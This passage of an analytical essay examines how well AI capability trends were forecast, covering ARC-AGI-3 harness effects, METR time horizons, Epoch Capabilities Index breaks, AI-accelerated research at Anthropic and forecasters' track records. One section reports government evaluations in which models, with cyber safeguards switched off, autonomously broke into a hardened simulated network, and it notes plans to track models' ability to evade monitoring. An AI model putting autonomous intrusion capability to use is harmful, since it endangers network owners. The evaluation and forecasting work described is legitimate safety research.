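The study covers one ability in small models, and researchers already knew which component to look for. Howe notes that most abilities of concern have no known early component, and that frontier developers train one model at a time, so they have no versions with the ability blocked to use for counting false alarms. In experiments on grokking, the delayed learning described earlier, Howe tried a more general warning sign that needed no labelled answers. It seemed at first to warn far in advance, but it failed a planned confirmation test because it had largely been detecting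 Howe's own changes to the training.

### When the training recipe changes

Forecasts from a family of models are most useful if developers train the next model much as they trained the earlier ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how long such forecasts stay valid. For each amount of pretraining compute, the researchers estimated a score that 98% of models should fall below, including models trained further after pretraining. They fitted these estimates to models from one period and checked them on models from the next three months.

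On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. That margin is fairly loose, because a share of 96% would mean that twice as many models had beaten the boundary as expected. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. These checks covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so they show that the boundaries were fairly stable over time, but not that the boundaries could predict the scores of larger models.

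The boundary for difficult mathematics problems kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the score on the 98% boundary rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who looked only at parameter counts would have missed nearly all of the improvement in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training could raise any of the boundaries. Their method would detect this only after new models started to exceed the old boundary.

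The successes still show that some emergent abilities can be predicted. For a known task and a familiar training recipe, forecasters have predicted larger models' scores when smaller models showed little or no sign of the ability. When Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities in 2022, forecasters had neither these methods nor most of the public models that Ruan and colleagues later used. That seems to be why performance on the four tasks that Ruan and colleagues predicted could not be forecast then.

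Developers are much better placed than outsiders to make such forecasts. Several of the methods need a series of smaller models trained with the same recipe, copies of a model saved partway through training, or the probabilities it gives to each token. Van Adrichem and colleagues found only one public series suited to their purpose among the five model families they studied. Outsiders would also have to wait for a model's release, while its developer could run these tests months earlier.

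Even a developer can use these methods only to predict abilities that someone has already thought of, because each method starts from a set of problems, a worked solution or a component that someone connects with an ability. Adding benchmarks helps only if they measure something the existing ones don't. The three factors that Ruan and colleagues found explain nearly all the variation in scores on the tests they chose, but nobody knows how many of a model's abilities those tests cover.

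## AI tests whose scores jumped

The two strongest recent candidates for a jump come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. It solved nearly all of a set of games on which the best score in March had been about 0.5%. It also broke into a simulated company network, something OpenAI's previous leading model had never done.

### Why scores leap in the middle of the range

Because benchmark scores trace an S-curve, they move fastest in the middle. Statisticians correct for this by converting a score p to its log-odds:

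log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

This is the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. It is zero at a score of 50%, negative below that and positive above, and it has no upper or lower limit. Equal steps in log-odds look very unequal as scores:

| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The two middle steps add 38 percentage points each, and the two outer steps add about 10 each. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a score's log-odds equal α(C − D), so if capability grows steadily, the log-odds on any one test do too. A forecaster can extend that trend in a straight line and convert the result back to a score.

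A drawback of converting scores to log-odds is that a handful of tasks can change the result a lot when the score is near 0% or 100%. A rise from 98% to 99.9% is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 18% to 82%.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, it recorded the median number of actions among the people who finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test measures both whether a model finishes and how efficiently it plays compared with that median.

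OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, gives its score as 99.9%. A Chinese press report, Huxiu's *GPT-6 Astra全面解析* (2026), contrasts this with a best score of 0.51% half a year earlier. That is about right. When the test came out on March 25, the leader was Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. On May 1, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for those two newer models. But several models then scored in between:

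| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 25 (test launch) | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 3 | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | September 3 | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The log-odds rose by about 12 units from the first row to the last, and 7.7 of those units came in the final six weeks. Taken at face value, this was a jump, and it remains after rescaling.

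The last two rows, however, show the same model, Astra, on two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compress long conversations. Changing the harness raised the log-odds by 6.4 units, more than all the progress on the standard harness from March to September. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on the setting.

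A footnote in OpenAI's results table marks only Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as coming from OpenAI's own harness, so the earlier models' scores presumably come from the standard one. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, since Astra doubled the previous best score without OpenAI's features. But these figures don't show how much of the remaining gain is due to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have scored far above 7.8% with its reasoning preserved.

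The size of the jump depends on the harness and the scale. Between March 25 and July 24, the best score's log-odds rose by about 1.1 units a month. At that rate, the 99.9% score came about five and a half months early. That estimate is fragile because 99.9% was the best score from six settings, and the setting with the most reasoning scored 98.6%. Using 98.6% instead cuts the jump to about three months. On the standard harness, the log-odds did not jump, although Astra was still three months early relative to a straight line through the raw percentages.

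The table below gives a hindcast for September 3 to show whether the 62.7% score could have been predicted. Each forecast extends the straight line, in log-odds, between the launch score and the best score at the time, and assumes each score was known on the day the model was released.

| Forecast made on | Best score so far | Forecast for September 3 |
|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 1.5% | 8% |
| July 9 | 7.8% | 27% |
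| July 24 | 30.2% | 66% |

Six weeks ahead, the line was only three percentage points too high. It was far off three months ahead because progress on the test sped up after May. With so few scores, the accuracy of the July forecast may be partly luck, and a line drawn only through the scores since May 28 would have given 83%. The acceleration is also hard to date, because ARC Prize changed its test prompt around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, and because Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, had no published score when Astra appeared, as Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra*.

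On the standard harness, the evidence points to a trend break in early summer followed by a smooth rise. An outsider in May could not have forecast September's level from these scores alone. Some published data suggested that models were closer to a jump than they looked. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 4.9% on an easier public set of games, about three times its score on the main set. Scores rise above near-zero sooner on easier versions of a test, which is also why giving models hints helps with forecasting. A longer record of scores on the public set might have shown the acceleration earlier.

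*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 entries in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% on the same test the following July. Contest entries ran under tighter limits, so part of that rise comes from the change in conditions. Still, someone who knew in March how quickly scores on the older test had risen had a reason to doubt that scores on the new one would stay below 1% for years.

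The 99.9% is different because outsiders had no score for any earlier model on a harness like OpenAI's, though OpenAI was able to produce one. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses, which should make the next comparison easier.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. It also observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. The observation gives some support to the "step-function" description, because it means a model's score on a single game can rise almost all at once. The model's overall score will still rise gradually if it comes to understand different games at different times.

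### One test against an index

Astra made a small gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee reports a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's ECI score was also almost exactly on trend. Using data as of September 1, two days before Astra's release, Epoch AI fitted a line to the models that had set records since reasoning models appeared. The line gives 165.3 for September 3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8 for the next record-setting model. The last record in the fit dated from June, so this was effectively a three-month extrapolation. Astra was ahead of the line by less than three weeks' progress, so any jump in general capability did not show up in the ECI.

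An index can miss a real jump. Suppose an index is a plain average of forty tests, and a new model scores 100% on one test where its predecessor scored 8%, but matches its predecessor on the rest. The average rises by 2.3 points, which looks like ordinary progress. The ECI has the same weakness, although it is not a plain average, because its formula treats a score far out of line with a model's other scores mostly as a quirk of that test. A score near 100% also adds little information, because the test is saturated.

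Losses on some tests can also cancel gains on others in an overall score. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, 61, on its index of general ability. Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol on a broad academic exam and about 80 rating points higher on long office projects. It scored about 80 rating points lower on a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, and 2 or 3 points lower on several other tests. Astra's results were also uneven across Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, below Fable 5.1's 167.

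A single test can mislead in the other direction, partly because people choose which one to talk about. OpenAI's announcement lists about forty results, and the most dramatic one made the headlines. This is how Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier, on six of the tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 3.0 |
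| Exploiting recent software flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.4 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.0 |

Someone who saw only one row would conclude that AI had leapt forward (top) or stalled (bottom). Tests also differ in steepness, which is α in Ho and colleagues' formula. If a test's tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do most of them, so a modest gain in capability raises the score sharply.

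An index of many tests is a better guide than a single test to how fast AI is improving in general, because errors and oddities on separate tests partly cancel. But its makers build it from the tests they have, and do not weight those tests by the consequences of a model passing them, so a smooth index gives little comfort to someone worried about one dangerous ability.

### A network that no earlier model could beat

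The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks without human help. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra starting access.

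*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test range took five months to build, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor in all 12. Henry de Zoete, the chief executive of AISI, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Pass-or-fail results from a few runs can't measure the size of a jump, even when scores go from all failures to all successes. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and eleven successes in eleven attempts are compatible with one as low as 76%. The gap between those rates is only 2.2 units of log-odds.

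Graded tests had already shown gains of roughly that size. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compared the same two models on problems in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy problems, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones, gains of 0.9 to 2.3 units. Neither model solved any problem in the top difficulty category. Irregular's difficulty labels can't be very precise, since Astra did better on hard problems than on medium ones. Still, the results make it more plausible that the ability improved by a large, graded amount than that it suddenly appeared from nothing.

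AISI had recorded partial progress on an earlier and easier simulated network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Anthropic's next model in the comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs (Blockport, *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*). A later version finished in 6 of 10 (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). One model was therefore already averaging half the steps when the pass rate was still zero.

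Outsiders had no such series to extend for Zero Energy, because AISI announced the failures and successes together on December 1. A count of how far GPT-5.6 Sol got, published in the summer, would have been the most useful warning. Progress also continues after a pass rate reaches 100%. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, so AISI can still compare them by time when their pass rates are the same.

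Before Astra's release, OpenAI gave a public warning of another kind, announcing that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. One way a model can reach that level is to plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something close to this. In September, almost three months before AISI published its result, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the level.

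So by early autumn, a forecaster who had read OpenAI's announcements should have thought it quite likely that Astra would get into a well-defended simulated network. Whether AISI forecast badly depends on when its staff formed their expectation. If they formed it when they began building the network, in spring or early summer, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Astra had been released, and the main public evidence was the progress on The Last Ones. If they still held it in November, they gave too little weight to what OpenAI had published. De Zoete's remark includes no date or probability, so nobody can score it.

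## Changes in the pace of AI progress since 2024

Since 2024, forecasters who extended trends in AI capability have been wrong mainly because the rate of progress changed. Sudden jumps in capability caused less error, because broad measures rose fairly smoothly even when scores on single tests jumped.

### The seven-month trend, twenty months later

In March 2025 the best model METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of about one hour. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend by twenty months, to November 2026, gives

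1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours. That is 4.8 doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months. On the old trend, AI would have reached 27 hours about 13 months later than it did.

The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7. This is close to the typical error of about 3.8 that the error formula for cost trends gives at this lead time, if AI is as volatile as other fast-improving technologies. The March 2025 paper also contained a better forecast. Its low-confidence trend for 2024 and early 2025, a doubling every four months, implies 32 hours by November 2026.

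Most of a year passed before the measurements clearly fit the faster trend better. The table starts both trends at one hour in March 2025 and compares them with METR's estimates for later models. All figures are in hours.

| Model | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 to 21 |
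| Claude Opus 4.5, measured again in January 2026 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

Both trends fit the first two rows. The slower trend fell outside the interval only in January 2026, when METR (2026) repeated its measurements with more tasks. On those tasks, GPT-5's interval starts at about two hours, which also excludes the slower trend. With the larger set of tasks, METR could therefore have had good evidence of the change by August 2025.

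ryan_greenblatt described how things looked that August. He had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5 managed a little over two. His estimate of the doubling time in 2025, about 135 days, made progress roughly 50% faster than the historical rate. He concluded that AI was probably improving somewhat faster than before, but not much. Five months later Cotra was still unsure whether the faster rate was real, so she set her median for the end of 2026 only a little above the old trend.

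The 4.2-month figure comes from comparing results on different sets of tasks, which can distort the rate. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Largely as a result, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

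Kinniment and colleagues then used a newer, harder task set. They put the current doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months. Ignoring the change of task set would give a doubling time of 3.3 months between March and November 2025 and 5.1 months over the following year, a slowdown of about a third. Their estimate shows no sign of a slowdown that large. Comparing results from different task sets shows roughly how far AI has come, but it is a poor way to tell whether the pace of progress has just changed.

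Within one set of tasks, estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of how long the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

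### The break of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a clearer break. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist says the slope of the best models' scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and was roughly constant before and after.

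This acceleration was not foreshadowed in public scores before OpenAI released o1-preview, but it was publicly known that step-by-step prompting helped large models with mathematics. Training models to reason this way was therefore an obvious thing to try. Outsiders could forecast that such training might help, but not when. They also had no reason to expect the slope to double, so the size of the break seems to have been unforecastable for them at the time.

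By a rough calculation, the break would have taken about eight months to stand out from noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a gain of about 17 points a year. If that was twice the old rate, new models were moving ahead of the old line by about 8.5 points a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 forecast of the next record score had a 90% range that extended 5.5 points above the central value. With that much noise, record-setting models would have risen above the range in spring 2025. But the index came out only that autumn, so the delay in noticing the break was partly due to a lack of measurement.

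The break may also involve a narrower range of skills than the index suggests. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, but that measure had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably.

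After the break, the new line held for almost two years. Astra's score in September 2026 was almost exactly on it. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. The line gave 165 for early September and rose 17 points a year, so it would have reached about 168 by Fable's release. Fable was about six points, or four months, ahead.

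Even that lead is uncertain, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in. By November, Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169. If the other top scores had risen as much, Fable's lead would be half as large. Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point".

### Anthropic since October 2025

METR has found evidence of another change of pace, at one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company has probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying data on released and unreleased models.

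The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI, which also covers unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is less certain than the interval suggests and would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

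METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI doing part of the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the unredacted evidence might not have settled the matter.

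Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose they supplied a share s of earlier progress. Their pace then has to rise by a factor of 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if the share was a half and 2.5 if it was two thirds.
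2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra puts this at four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold speed-up.

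Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold, which offers some support but is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be. The calculation also shows how much doubling the pace would require. If Cotra is right, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the present rate of progress.

Few people seem to have expected a change this large. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd thought AI had not made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Signs of the change became public six weeks before METR's report, when Anthropic's documentation for Claude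 Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

### One speed-up for each company

nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation. Separating the ECI by company shows that the break of 2024 was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. So the field has not accelerated twice, to four times its original pace. Each company has accelerated once, and nostalgebraist suggests that both did so for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

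The scores that Anthropic has published for older models fit the first part of this account. OpenAI's score rose from 127 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 149 with o3 in April 2025, or about 24 points a year. Anthropic's rose from 130 in June 2024 to 140 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 15 points a year. The acceleration METR measured also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models, as one would expect if the industry's leader had already sped up in 2024. METR suggests two other possible reasons for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

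The account is weaker on the cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so nostalgebraist has to assume that Anthropic's reinforcement learning became large enough to matter only months later. A late start also would not rule out help from AI. METR thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025, so reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance sustained it.

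The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic gained once from a new training method, its scores should keep rising in a straight line, at about 29 points a year. If AI is speeding up the research that improves AI, the rate should keep rising. If the rate doubled again over the next year, Anthropic's best score after six months would be about four points above the straight line, which is within the usual noise, and it would take about seven months to leave the 90% range. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, so outsiders may have to wait more than half that time for clear evidence.

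A jump could also explain part of the change. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos, a much larger model than its predecessors, brought a single jump while the underlying rate stayed the same. The unreleased models rule that out. But when dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, the new rate would be about 25, and the versions with and without a jump would differ by only about four points after another year.

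### Curves that level off

Some researchers have expected the pace to fall instead. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-curve with a ceiling, to the growth of time horizons and concluded that a plateau was approaching. The idea is reasonable in general, because most kinds of exponential growth eventually slow down, but it is hard to predict when that will happen from data that don't yet show a slowdown.

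METR rejects sigmoid fits because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. If the true ceiling were 50 hours, the sigmoid would be only 10% below an exponential when the horizon reached five hours. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was about five hours, could have been off by a factor of two in either direction.

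Later measurements are strong evidence against a plateau near the level of early 2026. A sigmoid is steepest at half its ceiling, so if growth had already begun to slow in late 2025, when the time horizon was five hours, the horizon should level off at about ten hours. METR estimated 12 hours for the next model and 27 hours for the best public models in November. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, and the 27-hour estimate comes from different tasks. But the ECI also rose faster in November than its earlier trend, and neither series appears to be approaching a ceiling.

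AI progress could still follow a sigmoid with a much higher ceiling. Forecasters who predict this should state the ceiling and a date, because otherwise no number of new records could disprove the prediction.

### Shorter horizons on real work

Another objection is that benchmark trends measure the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models of early September, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that the companies could rely on AI only for tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

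METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it, which suggests that real work is harder than benchmark tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI, but Fable scored 17 percentage points higher on these tasks, so models with similar ECI scores can differ in usefulness.

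Some of the gap could come from the 80% threshold. Nobody could complete some real requests, for example because a file is missing, and Naam discusses this among the replies to his argument. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach the threshold at any task length. The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain because it depends on converting ECI scores into hours, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb, five points for each doubling of the horizon, dates from the index's launch.

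A constant gap between benchmarks and real work matters less to a forecaster than it seems, because a factor of 33 is only five doublings. At METR's latest pace, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will become steadily less reliable for predicting what AI can do at work. However, four months is too short to establish a trend, and METR needed most of a year to confirm a change in its own series.

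### Inputs that might give warning

Capability scores show a change of pace only after it has happened, so forecasters would like to find an earlier sign in what goes into the models. Computing power, the most obvious input to check, did not signal the 2024 acceleration in capability, because its own growth was slowing. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since.

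One reason is that algorithms have mattered more. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. Outsiders who forecast capability from training compute were therefore often using inflated figures for a secondary cause. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. A shortage could slow algorithmic progress later.

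Pretraining loss reflects compute and algorithms but not reinforcement learning. The figures below come from Kaplan's article, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but a lower capability score than either reasoning model. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed the 2024 break, because GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss.

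Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss of OpenAI's models (the logarithm of their perplexity) has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, based on 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own code. The ECI showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model with a better loss might gain less from reasoning at length, so its final scores would improve less than its loss does.

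The break in loss may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of research at once. The fitted line fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, which is compatible with this explanation. If all the earlier improvement came outside a two-year stall, the normal rate would have been around 0.05 a year, and two missed years would account for about 0.1. But GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, already had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, so progress had not stopped completely. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

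So far, loss did not predict one break in capability and predicted another that has not appeared in the index. It could still prove useful if capability starts to improve faster in the coming months, but two cases are too few to judge it.

A more direct sign would be how much of the research AI does and how much it speeds that research up. If AI feeds back into its own development, both should rise before capability does, since a new method takes months to reach a finished model. Anthropic says it will track general capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and that it will share data with OpenAI and others. For now, outsiders have only METR's broad estimate of that speed-up, without most of the evidence behind it.

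## How forecasters of AI have scored

Forecasters of AI progress in 2025 had to judge whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and enough of their forecasts have now come due to check those judgments. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his review is better evidence about particular misses than about how often forecasters miss.

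The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, provides a more systematic record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of leading AI companies, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. On many questions, each person gives a median and 25th and 75th percentiles. An earlier survey by the website AI Digest recruited 421 respondents, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

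The table also includes *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The last column shows the result of extending a simple trend from the date of the forecast. For FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the first figure comes from a straight line fitted to the percentages and the second from a straight line fitted to their log-odds. For time horizons, the first figure assumes a doubling every seven months and the second a doubling every four.

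| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result | Simple trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize standing around 2054 | September 2026 | None |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | FrontierMath: 40% at the end of 2025 | 41% | 70% or over 99% |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | Three AI companies' yearly revenue: $16 billion at the end of 2025 | $30 billion | At most $19 billion |
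| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs): 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 72% if nothing changed |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | FrontierMath: 31% at the end of 2025 | 41% | 34% or 77% |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | FrontierMath: 55% at the end of 2027 | 94% by September 2026 | 77% or nearly 100% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 10% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | Solved in September 2026 | None |
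| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems): 14% at the end of 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Too little data |
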